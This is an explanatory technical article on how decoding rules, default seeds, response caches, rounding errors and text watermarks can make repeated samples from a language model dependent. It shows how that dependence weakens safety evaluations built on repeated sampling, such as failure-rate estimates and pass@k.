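# How Pseudorandom and Deterministic Decoding Affects Safety Evaluations Based on Repeated Sampling

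## Why evaluations draw many samples from a language model

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model does something its developers don't want it to do, such as giving instructions for a weapon or inventing a medical fact. Most models will usually give two different responses to the same prompt sent twice, and occasionally only one of them is a refusal. Some evaluators therefore send the same prompt tens, hundreds or thousands of times and count the failures. Each complete response is one sample.

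Drawing many samples per prompt departs from the usual practice. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, describes the standard safety benchmark as collecting one response per prompt, often with the randomness switched off, and averaging over prompts. But people query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, so a failure too rare to turn up in a single response will still reach users. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies harmful outputs with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion.

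Evaluators draw conclusions from a count of failures by treating the responses as independent, like separate tosses of a coin. Whether the responses are independent depends on the source of the random numbers used to generate them.

### The next-token distribution

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Given the text so far, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives the next-token distribution, a list of probabilities, one per token, that add up to one. The software around the model picks a token from this list, appends it to the text and runs the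 model again, until the response is complete.

The network computes how likely each token is, and a separate operation then chooses one at random. Aboulalaâ complains that most accounts skip over this second step.

The rest of this section uses an invented example in which the prompt is a harmful request and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The model gives probability 0.6 to "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), 0.3 to "Sorry" and 0.1 to "Sure". We assume that a response beginning with "Sure" goes on to comply.

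Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Here the first token is always "I", so an evaluator who looked only at greedy responses would never see the one response in ten that begins with "Sure". A long greedy response is also unrepresentative of what the model usually writes. If the top token has probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps, ordinary sampling reproduces the whole greedy text with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

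The temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the distribution of token probabilities before a token is sampled. The software divides every logit by T before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, which is why engineers also call greedy decoding "temperature zero".

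| Token | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Sorry | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Sure | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0 |

So the same model, given the same prompt, starts with "Sure" 2% of the time at one setting and 19% at another. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.85, it would keep only "I" and "Sorry", and "Sure" could not occur in any number of samples. A failure rate therefore depends on the decoding settings as well as the model and the prompt.

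### Two ways to turn random numbers into a token

Once the list is final, the software draws from it, usually starting with a uniform random number, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

Inverse-CDF sampling uses the cumulative distribution function (CDF), the running total of the probabilities, and needs one uniform number for each token it generates. The software lays the possible tokens end to end along a line of length 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. In the example, "I" covers 0 to 0.6, "Sorry" covers 0.6 to 0.9 and "Sure" covers 0.9 to 1. The software then draws a uniform number u and takes the token whose stretch contains it, so 0.31 gives "I", 0.72 gives "Sorry" and 0.95 gives "Sure". This selects each token with the correct probability because the chance that u falls in a stretch equals the length of that stretch. Aboulalaâ compares it to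 throwing a dart at the line.

The Gumbel-max rule draws a uniform random number u for every token in the vocabulary. The software scores each token as log p − log(−log u), where p is the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest score. The term −log(−log u) is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape. The following calculation uses the uniform numbers 0.50, 0.40 and 0.93.

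| Token | log p | u | −log(−log u) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | −0.51 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.14 |
| Sorry | −1.20 | 0.40 | 0.09 | −1.12 |
| Sure | −2.30 | 0.93 | 2.62 | 0.32 |

"Sure" is selected, although it is the least probable token, because its random number is high. With the other two numbers unchanged, it is selected only if its u is above about 0.89.

It is not obvious that this gives each token its proper share. The proof in *CertMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking, rewrites the scores in a way that makes it easier to see. Picking the highest score is the same as picking the smallest value of −log(u)/p, and that quantity behaves like the random wait for an atom to decay, with an average wait of 1/p. "I" has an average wait of 1.67 and "Sure" an average wait of 10. In a race between such waits, each token comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total decay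 rate. The rates here are the probabilities themselves, which add up to one, so "Sure" comes first exactly one time in ten. (In the draw above the three waits were 1.16, 3.05 and 0.73.)

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that most modern serving programs, including the widely used vLLM, apply Gumbel-max because it runs faster on graphics processors, while the Hugging Face library applies the inverse-CDF rule. A 500-token response takes 500 uniform random numbers under the inverse-CDF rule and 25 million under Gumbel-max with a vocabulary of 50,000. Under both rules, though, the probabilities and random numbers together fully determine each token, which is the property that matters here.

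### What a seed does

Ordinary software computes its uniform numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that starts from a single number, the seed, and produces a long stream of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same stream. If the generator supplies 0.50, 0.40 and 0.93 in the example above, the response begins with "Sure", and it will do so again whenever someone restarts the generator from that seed.

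People use seeds mainly to repeat a computation and get the same result, but with language models the repetition is not quite perfect. The sampling step is deterministic once the seed is fixed, as Karvonen and colleagues note, but the logits can vary slightly because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe in which "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny numerical change can reverse their order, and from that word on even two greedy responses may differ. This variation is an unintended effect of the hardware, so evaluations should not rely on it for the randomness they need.

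Whether a fixed seed undermines repeated sampling depends on where the evaluator sets it. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, reports evaluating with eight responses per question, a temperature of 0.6 and a fixed random seed of 0. In a methods section, "fixed seed" can describe either of two procedures. If a program sets the seed once and then draws eight responses in a row, each response uses a new part of the pseudorandom stream, and the responses will normally differ. If the program instead sends eight separate requests, each with seed 0, the generator restarts every time, and the evaluator gets the same response eight times unless small numerical differences between runs change the output.

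### Independent samples

Two samples are independent if, given the model, the prompt and the settings, knowing one does not help predict the other. The chance that both fail is then the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails.

Independence matters at two levels, which are easy to confuse. Within one response, the software uses a new random number at each token, which makes the finished text a correct draw from the model's distribution over whole responses. The software must also use new random numbers for each new response. If it does the first but not the second, each response looks normal when read alone, and the problem lies only in how the responses relate to one another.

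Suppose a model fails on some prompt with probability p. One sample is free of failure with probability 1 − p. Two independent samples are both free of failure with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n tries is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

This formula gives the probability of getting at least one head in n tosses of a biased coin, and most of what evaluators do with repeated samples is based on it. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand responses (p = 0.001), it gives these values.

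| Samples (n) | Chance of no failure | Chance of at least one | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 95.0% | 3 |

An evaluator who asks once will almost certainly miss the failure, but asking 3,000 times will almost certainly reveal it. The last two columns agree only while n times p is small. Angell and colleagues apply the formula to a model that gets a million queries a day and fails on one in a million, and they approximate the answer as 1, which is the expected number of failures per day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%.

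If all 3,000 requests used the same random numbers, the evaluator would have 3,000 copies of one response, and the chance of finding the failure would drop from 95% to 0.1%, the same as for a single request. If the software cycled through 100 distinct sets of random numbers, the right value of n would be 100 and the chance would be 9.5%. The expected number of failures is 3 in every case, so the average failure rate over many such evaluations would not reveal the duplication. Independent samples usually produce a few failures, whereas 3,000 copies produce none in 99.9% of evaluations and 3,000 in the other 0.1%.

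### What evaluators use repeated samples for

Four uses of repeated sampling matter for safety. One is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures before other people do. The simplest attack is to repeat a request the model has refused. Angell and colleagues argue that stopping after one or a few responses can create a false sense of security.

Evaluations also draw many samples to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied this measure to computer programs and gave the estimator that later work still uses. When "success" means a harmful response, pass@k is the attack success rate at k.

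Evaluators also treat agreement between samples as a sign of confidence. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) takes a majority vote over sampled answers, and *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) treats claims that change from sample to sample as probably made up. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) looks for confabulations, which it defines as wrong answers that are sensitive to irrelevant details such as the random seed.

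Finally, evaluators draw many samples to limit how high the rate of a rare failure could still be when they have seen none. If the failure rate were 0.001, 3,000 independent samples would include at least one failure 95% of the time, so 3,000 samples without a failure are decent evidence that the rate is lower.

All four rest on the assumption that the samples are independent draws from the model's distribution. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, list it among their modelling assumptions, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) calls it critical to the pass@k estimator. Broadwater treated each response as an independent trial and checked the data for duplicated generations before analysing any failures. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *QuasiMoTTo*, deliberately make their samples dependent to cover more of the possible answers with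 fewer attempts. The standard estimator no longer applied, so they had to build a new one.

The assumption is usually reasonable, since software that draws fresh random numbers for every request satisfies it. But whether it holds depends on the software around the model, which evaluators often do not control and sometimes cannot inspect. That software may fix the random numbers, store and reuse them, or compute them from the text, as some serving systems and text watermarks do. The question is how large an error this can cause in each of the four uses, and how an evaluator could notice and correct it.

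## True, pseudorandom and correlated random numbers

Almost every random number used to generate a language model's responses comes from a deterministic calculation. This alone can't make an evaluation unsound, or hardly any evaluation would be sound. The problem is giving several samples the same or related random numbers, which would be just as harmful if the numbers came from a physical source.

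### Four sources of random numbers

Physical randomness comes from measuring an unpredictable process, such as thermal noise in a circuit or small irregularities in a clock. Operating systems collect these measurements in an entropy pool. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) notes that physical sources are too slow to supply most applications directly. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) points out that physical randomness also makes a program hard to check, because nobody can rerun it with the same numbers.

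Ordinary pseudorandom generators are designed to be fast and to pass statistical tests, but not necessarily to resist prediction. For example, anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs of the Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, can work out its internal state and compute the rest of the stream.

A cryptographically secure generator has a stronger guarantee, which is that no feasible computation can tell its output from true random numbers noticeably better than by guessing. In theory, a computation is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length, though in practice the term covers anything that existing computers could finish. *It Is High Time We Let Go Of The Mersenne Twister* (Vigna, 2019) gives the example of AES, a standard cipher, in counter mode. The software picks a secret key, encrypts the numbers k, k + 1, k + 2 and so on, and uses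 the encrypted blocks as random numbers. Finding a bias in them would amount to finding a weakness in AES.

A pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input, which can be a counter, a name or a paragraph of text, and returns a random-looking number. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) describes it as direct access to the bits of a pseudorandom sequence too long to read through. Two people who share a key can each attach the same random-looking number to the same text without communicating. This is useful in cryptography, but software that feeds in the same text twice under the same key also gets the same "random" number twice.

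### What machine-learning frameworks use

Prabhu and colleagues surveyed the random number generators in widely used machine-learning software. Their survey focused on training and attackers, but language-model software often builds on the same frameworks.

| Framework | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, on the main processor | Mersenne Twister | Operating system's randomness |
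| PyTorch, on graphics processors | Philox | Operating system's randomness |
| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system's randomness |
| JAX | ThreeFry | None: the user must supply one |
| Keras | That of the framework underneath | The fixed text "global_seed" |
| TF.Keras | That of TensorFlow | A whole number from 1 to a billion |
| NumPy | PCG64 | Operating system's randomness |

None of these default generators is cryptographically secure. Philox has a fairly similar design to a secure generator, since it passes a counter through a cipher, but Dahiya and colleagues note that its designers weakened the cipher to make it faster. As far as Prabhu and colleagues could tell, none of the projects they studied ran a full battery of statistical tests on its generator.

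Security engineers avoid seeds taken from the clock or from a small range because an attacker can guess them. For an evaluator, a guessable seed is usually acceptable, and the greater concern is two programs getting the same seed. If 3,000 programs each drew a seed between 1 and a billion, the chance of any two matching would be about 0.4%. With 100,000 programs, a match would be nearly certain, but only about five pairs would match, which would hardly affect a failure rate. A fixed default such as "global_seed" is much worse because all 3,000 programs would use the same stream of random numbers.

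### The argument that pseudorandomness is harmless

Goldreich introduces the idea with a coin toss. Alice flips a coin and Bob guesses the result while the coin is still in the air. The coin's motion already determines how it will land, but Bob can't do the calculation in time, so the result is effectively random to him and he is right half the time. A computer with accurate measurements of the motion might do better.

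The same reasoning applies to an evaluation, provided that it uses a cryptographically secure generator and meets three conditions:

1. The whole evaluation, including every run of the model and the calculation of the final estimate, is a feasible computation.
2. Every sample uses a different input to the generator, such as a new part of the stream.
3. Whoever chose the key or seed did so without regard to the results.

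It follows that replacing true random numbers with pseudorandom ones can't noticeably shift any estimate.

Replacing true random numbers with the output of a secure generator can't noticeably change how often an evaluation gives each verdict. Suppose an evaluation gave the verdict "unsafe" in 30% of runs with true random numbers and in 40% of runs with the generator. Someone with a stream of numbers of unknown origin could then feed it into the evaluation and guess "generator" if the verdict was "unsafe" and "true randomness" otherwise. If both origins were equally likely, this guess would be right 55% of the time, and repeating the test on many streams from the same kind of source would identify the source. But no feasible computation can distinguish a secure generator from true randomness, so the gap can't exist. Goldreich makes the same argument in *Computational Randomness*, a survey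 from the late 1980s.

We can estimate the size of this shift for a real cipher, AES in counter mode. An evaluation with 3,000 responses of 500 tokens each needs about 75 billion random numbers under the Gumbel-max rule with a vocabulary of 50,000. AES in counter mode never produces the same 128-bit block twice under one key, whereas a truly random source occasionally would. Even if every number used a whole block, this difference could change the probability of any verdict by less than one part in 10^17, and a larger shift would require a way of breaking AES.

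Searching for prompts that reveal the difference does not help either. Goldreich proves that although there may be inputs on which the generator changes a program's behaviour, finding one is infeasible. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024) extend the argument to language models in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. They replace most of a model's random numbers with outputs of a pseudorandom function, and prove that nobody without the key can feasibly tell the altered model from the original, even by choosing each prompt based on earlier responses.

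All of this assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, which no one has proved. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist.

### Where the argument can fail

Any completed evaluation was a feasible computation, so the first condition is hardly in doubt. The generator is the more likely problem, because the guarantee covers every feasible computation only if the generator is cryptographically secure, and the usual default generators are not.

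Vigna shows that a weak generator can distort the result of an ordinary calculation. He filled 1,024-by-1,024 matrices with random zeros and ones and counted the odd coefficients in a polynomial that mathematicians routinely compute from a matrix. About half, or 512, should be odd. AES in counter mode gave an average of 512.9, but a small version of the Mersenne Twister gave 319.4. The full-size version has the same defect, but detecting it takes a larger matrix.

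Language-model sampling probably doesn't have this problem. The Mersenne Twister's defect is a linear relationship between the bits of its output. Vigna quotes two experts on such generators, L'Ecuyer and Panneton, who think it very unlikely to cause trouble once a program has transformed the numbers nonlinearly, though the problem in Vigna's own example persisted through some simple transformations. A language model's sampler compares the numbers with constantly changing token probabilities, and each choice then passes through a huge network before it affects the next, so a linear pattern seems unlikely to correlate with the model's failures. This is only a judgement, and Goldreich warns that a generator that has passed many tests may still fail a new one. An evaluator who wants a proof can use a secure generator.

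The condition on how people choose the seed is easier to violate. Suppose a model fails in 3% of its responses to a prompt. An evaluator who draws 100 samples has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. An evaluator who tries 20 seeds has a 62% chance of finding at least one that gives a clean result, and can then publish that seed so that others can reproduce the result. True randomness would not prevent this, since the evaluator could still repeat the experiment 20 times and report only the best run.

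Researchers have studied this problem mostly for training seeds. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, examined image classifiers and found that most seeds gave similar accuracy while a few gave very different results. Picard suspects that many published results are overstated because researchers have, perhaps unintentionally, kept the lucky seeds. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect across a collection of 2,047 datasets. Picking the best of ten seeds raised a classifier's score by 0.045 on average, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The gain vanished once a dataset had about 5,000 rows. I expect that choosing among sampling seeds also matters most when each evaluation is small.

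*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) discusses why one shouldn't simply keep the best seed. Differential privacy protects the people in a training set by adding random noise, and its mathematical guarantee holds only if the seed is random. The argument above also requires random seeds, because it concerns the average over them. A seed of 0 isn't randomly chosen, but if the evaluator settled on it before seeing any results, there is no reason to expect it to favour the model.

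Somebody other than the evaluator may also interfere. Dahiya and colleagues showed that manipulated generators can produce false certificates of robustness for image classifiers.

Even with a better generator, samples need different inputs. Cryptographers define a pseudorandom function by comparing it with a truly random function, which we can picture as a table with a physically random number for every possible input. Looking up the same entry twice gives the same number, so two samples that use the same input will share their random numbers even if those numbers are perfectly random.

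Christ and colleagues avoid repeating an input by giving every response its own identifier and computing the number for each token from that identifier and the token's position. Without the identifier, tokens at the same position in different responses would use the same number, and a reader who compared several responses would notice the correlation.

Reused inputs are therefore the main concern for repeated sampling. Defects in ordinary generators would matter only if they happened to match a model's failures, which is unlikely, and an evaluator can deal with seed selection by fixing the seed in advance. But software can reuse inputs without the evaluator's knowledge, and 3,000 samples can then provide no more information than one.

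### Marginal and joint distributions

The marginal distribution of a sample gives the probability of each possible value of that sample alone. The joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of values across a set of samples, so it includes any dependence between them. Reusing random numbers can leave every marginal distribution exactly right and still change the joint distribution completely.

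In the earlier three-token example with the inverse-CDF rule, a response begins with "Sure", and so complies with the harmful request, when its uniform number is above 0.9. The numbers for two responses could be independent (u and v), identical (u and u) or opposed (u and 1 − u). Li and colleagues mention the opposed pair as a simple case of dependent numbers with correct marginals, since 1 − u is uniform between 0 and 1 if u is.

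| Pair | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | At least one fails | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (u, v) | 10% | 10% | 1% | 19% | 0.21 |
| Identical (u, u) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Opposed (u, 1 − u) | 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |

The expected failure rate is 10% for all three pairs. Let a be the probability that only the first response fails, b the probability that only the second fails, and c the probability that both fail. Each response has a probability p of failing, here 10%, so a + c = p and b + c = p. The expected number of failures is a + b + 2c, because the case where both fail counts twice. This equals (a + c) + (b + c), or 2p, so the expected failure rate across the two responses is p, whatever the value of c.

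To prove this for n responses, let F₁ be 1 if the first response fails and 0 if it doesn't, and so on up to Fₙ. Each has an expected value of p. The expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values (linearity of expectation), so the average has an expected value of (p + p + … + p)/n = p. The proof doesn't require the responses to be independent.

The chance of at least one failure, however, is a + b + c = 2p − c, so it depends on how often the two responses fail together. If the failure rate p is at most one half, c can be anywhere from 0 to p, so the chance of at least one failure can be anywhere from p to 2p. With n responses, the range is from p to np (or to 1, if np is greater than 1). An evaluator who knows only that each response has the right distribution cannot tell where in this range the chance lies.

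The spread of the average depends on c too. For two responses its variance is

[p(1 − p) + (c − p²)] / 2

where c − p² is the covariance, the amount by which joint failures exceed what independence would give. For n identical copies the variance is n times what it would be for independent samples (survey statisticians call such a factor the design effect). If the failure rate is 0.001, the average of 3,000 independent samples has a standard deviation of about 0.06 percentage points. For 3,000 copies it is about 3.2 percentage points. The average is still unbiased, but only in the sense that its errors would cancel out over many evaluations with different random numbers.

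The apparent improvement from opposed numbers in the table depends on where the tokens lie along the line. If the software had placed "Sure" in the middle, from 0.45 to 0.55, u would fall in that range exactly when 1 − u did. Either both responses would fail or neither would, just as with identical numbers.

Dependence between random numbers can also be useful. Li and colleagues create it by spreading the numbers evenly, a technique called quasi-Monte Carlo sampling. Evaluators who compare two models can give both models the same seeds so that chance affects them in the same way.

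### Coupled samples and repetitive models

Samples are coupled if each has the right marginal distribution but they depend on one another because they share random numbers. Coupled samples often look alike, so they are easy to confuse with independent samples from a model that has low entropy on the prompt, meaning that it nearly always produces the same output.

Goldreich states that two independent random variables are always equal only if each puts all its probability on a single value. Greedy decoding does this, apart from numerical noise. If decoding can produce more than one output for a prompt, independent samples must sometimes differ. In the three-token example, two independent first tokens match with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, while two that share a random number always match.

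Identical responses are stronger evidence of a sampling problem when the model's probability is spread over many possible responses. If a model gives the same short refusal 98% of the time, ten independent samples will all be that refusal about 82% of the time. For a long answer, where no single text has a probability above 1%, the chance that ten independent samples are identical is at most 10^−18.

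Whether samples are independent affects what an evaluator can conclude from them. Suppose all 3,000 responses to a harmful request are the same refusal. If the samples are independent, this is good evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because the repetition reflects the model's behavior rather than the way it was sampled. But if the samples share all their random numbers, the evaluator has in effect seen only one refusal, and a model that fails half the time would produce that result half the time.

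Changing the random numbers while keeping the model, prompt and settings the same will often show whether samples are alike because they share random numbers or because the model is repetitive. Coupled samples from a varied model will change together, while a repetitive model will mostly keep giving the same refusal. But when a repetitive model also reuses its random numbers, a few new seeds may all produce that refusal, and the evaluator will see no sign of the reuse.

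## How serving software comes to reuse the same random numbers

Developers usually build in this kind of reuse on purpose. A fixed seed lets them reproduce a bug, a cache saves money, and a watermark lets a company recognise text its model generated. None of these features makes a single response look odd, so an evaluator who collects many responses to one prompt can get full or partial copies without noticing.

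### Seeds set by default

The serving program vLLM starts from seed 0 unless its operator chooses another. According to the *Reproducibility* page of vLLM's documentation, operators of its V1 engine can change this seed but can't remove it. This is because a model often runs as several worker processes, which have to pick the same tokens for features such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts a few tokens and the large model checks them.

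The default seed is harmless within one run, because vLLM sets it only once, at start-up. But it can lead to duplicate responses when an evaluator restarts the program and pools the results. Suppose 30 jobs each load the model, draw 100 responses to one prompt and stop. Every job starts from seed 0 and sends the same requests in the same order, so in the worst case the 3,000 responses are 30 copies of the same 100. Giving each job its own seed prevents this.

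The copies may not be exact, because vLLM doesn't guarantee reproducible results by default. It can schedule requests differently from run to run. To get exact repetition, the operator must make the scheduling deterministic or turn on batch invariance (explained below), and must also use the same hardware and vLLM version.

Making vLLM's scheduling deterministic also makes the model run in the same process as the evaluator's script, so vLLM sets the seeds of that script's Python and NumPy generators too. A script that picks its prompts at random after loading the model would then pick the same prompts in every job.

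SGLang, another open-source serving program, has a deterministic mode that is off by default. In this mode, it applies a default seed of 42 to each request sent without one, rather than setting the seed once at start-up. Sending the same prompt 3,000 times without a seed then produces the same response 3,000 times, even at a temperature of 1.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a post by the team that built SGLang's deterministic mode, describes how the mode works. PyTorch's usual sampling function can give a request different results depending on what else is in the batch. The team replaced it with a version of the Gumbel-max rule that takes its noise from a hash function, which scrambles its input into a random-looking number. The seed is part of that input, so the same token probabilities with the same seed always give the same token. The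 team ran 50 trials of each of several tests and counted the different outputs. The counts ranged from 1 to 18 in normal mode and were all 1 in deterministic mode.

SGLang's documentation recommends sending a different seed with each request to get several responses to one prompt. This works well for evaluations because the responses vary and anyone can reproduce them. But a seed sent with a request takes effect even when deterministic mode is off, except under speculative decoding, so a script that sends the same seed every time can get duplicate responses in either mode.

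### Response caches

A response cache stores a model's output and, when it receives the same request again, returns that output without any new sampling.

Inspect's *Caching* describes a cache that users can turn on in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. Inspect then reuses a stored response if a new request has the same model name and address, message history, generation settings, available tools and epoch number. An epoch is one pass through the test questions, so an evaluator who wants ten samples per question runs ten epochs. Matching on the epoch number gives each epoch its own response. If the user sets `per_epoch=False`, Inspect ignores the epoch number, and later epochs can receive the response stored in the first.

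Duplicates can arise even when the epoch number is included. Stored responses last a week by default, so an evaluator who repeats a ten-epoch run the next day gets the same ten responses back. Pooling the two runs gives twenty responses but only ten different draws. An automated attacker that restarts the same conversation several times within one epoch would also get the stored reply each time, because the request has not changed.

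None of this matters if the evaluator is changing only the scoring code. Inspect's documentation recommends the cache for that purpose, because the evaluator wants the same responses again and avoids paying to regenerate them. It also warns that a model name such as "gpt-5.5" may later point to a newer version, and the cache would still return text from the old one.

Many model providers offer prompt caching, which avoids reprocessing a prompt that the provider has recently seen, but the model still samples a new response.

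Caches can also make a grader (a model that decides whether a response counts as a failure) look more consistent than it is. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a grader called Luna judged 82 items twice, the second time with the cache bypassed. The two verdicts agreed on 71 items, but they would have agreed on all 82 with the cache on.

### Greedy decoding and rounding errors

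Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so repeated responses to a prompt should be identical. On a busy server they often differ, but this variation is not a sample of what the model might write.

The variation comes from rounding, which depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, gives the example of adding 0.1, 10^20 and −10^20. Adding 0.1 and 10^20 first gives a total of 0, because rounding the large sum removes the 0.1, whereas adding 10^20 and −10^20 first gives 0.1.

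The post shows that the order of the additions varies mainly because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software divides up the additions differently for large and small batches to keep the processor busy, so batch size affects the rounding in the calculations for each request. That size depends on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because a graphics processor does thousands of calculations at once and they finish unpredictably, but repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time.

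Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The lab then switched to batch-invariant routines, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with these routines and 26 seconds without them.

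Besides batch size, the number and type of graphics processors can change greedy responses, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

Rounding errors don't follow the model's probabilities, so the eighty different responses aren't a sample from the model's distribution. Rounding errors can change a greedy choice only where the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. Ordinary sampling would choose those two tokens about equally often, but rounding split the Feynman responses 992 to 8. That ratio depended on server traffic and would be different on another day.

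Rounding also can't reveal less likely tokens. In the three-token example, no realistic rounding error would put "Sure" ahead of "I", however many greedy responses the evaluator collected. Batch-invariant routines make this problem obvious but don't cause it, since the variation they remove never came from sampling the model's distribution.

Greedy decoding is a sensible choice for a grader, though, because an evaluator wants consistent verdicts on each response. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined the grader in aisev, the Japan AI Safety Institute's open-source evaluation code. The code sets neither a temperature nor a seed, so the model provider's default temperature of 1.0 applies, and borderline responses switch between pass and fail across identical runs. As the title suggests, setting the temperature to zero is necessary for consistent grading but doesn't guarantee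 it.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a similar pattern in a grader called Jev, which gives a probability that a response meets a criterion. On one dataset, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once in five passes, and all of those had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An evaluator who ignores these changes will mistake some of the grader's variation for variation in the model under test.

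### How a watermark chooses tokens

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a company check whether its model wrote a text. Many watermarks use context-seeded sampling, in which the software computes its random numbers from a secret key and the preceding tokens.

In August 2026, the EU began requiring AI providers to mark generated content, so evaluators are increasingly likely to encounter text watermarks. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, OpenAI uses textGrain, and Meta has released TextSeal. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a version of SynthID-Text for future Claude models, which Anthropic is applying worldwide. vLLM also includes a watermark. Once an operator has set it up, it applies to every request that doesn't opt out (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *SOLO*).

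The easiest design to follow is the Gumbel-max watermark, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, set out its steps:

1. The model computes the probability p of every token in the vocabulary, after any adjustment for temperature and top-p.
2. The software takes the last h tokens of the text. In vLLM's default watermark, h is 4.
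3. It hashes these tokens with the secret key and gets a number ξ (the Greek letter xi) between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary.
4. It picks the token with the largest value of ξ^(1/p), adds it to the text and returns to step 1.

This is the Gumbel-max rule in another form. Taking logarithms shows that the token with the largest ξ^(1/p) also has the smallest −log(ξ)/p, which is its waiting time in the race described earlier. The calculation below uses the same numbers as that example.

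| Token | p | ξ | ξ^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Sorry | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Sure | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

The sampler picks "Sure", as before. The only difference is that the three values of ξ now come from the key and the text instead of an ordinary generator.

To check a text for the watermark, the company recomputes ξ for each token. The rule favours tokens with high values, so a watermarked text contains more of them than chance would explain. The usual test adds up −log(1 − ξ) over the tokens. This averages 1 per token in text written without the key, compared with 2.66 for "Sure" in this example.

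Even a perfect function for producing ξ returns the same numbers for the same key and context, so the choice of function matters less than its inputs. vLLM includes a Philox-based function that computes each number from the key, the context and the candidate token.

### One response is undistorted, but several are not

Suppose the company chooses its key at random and we look at a single response. At the first token, every candidate gets a number that is, for practical purposes, uniform between 0 and 1, so the rule selects each token with its proper probability p. The second token has a different context and therefore gets new numbers, independent of the first set, so the rule again selects correctly. As long as no context repeats, the probability of a whole response is the product

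p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × p(third token, given the first two) × …

which is its probability without a watermark. A watermark with this property is distortion-free for one response: averaged over the possible keys, the marginal distribution of that response is unchanged.

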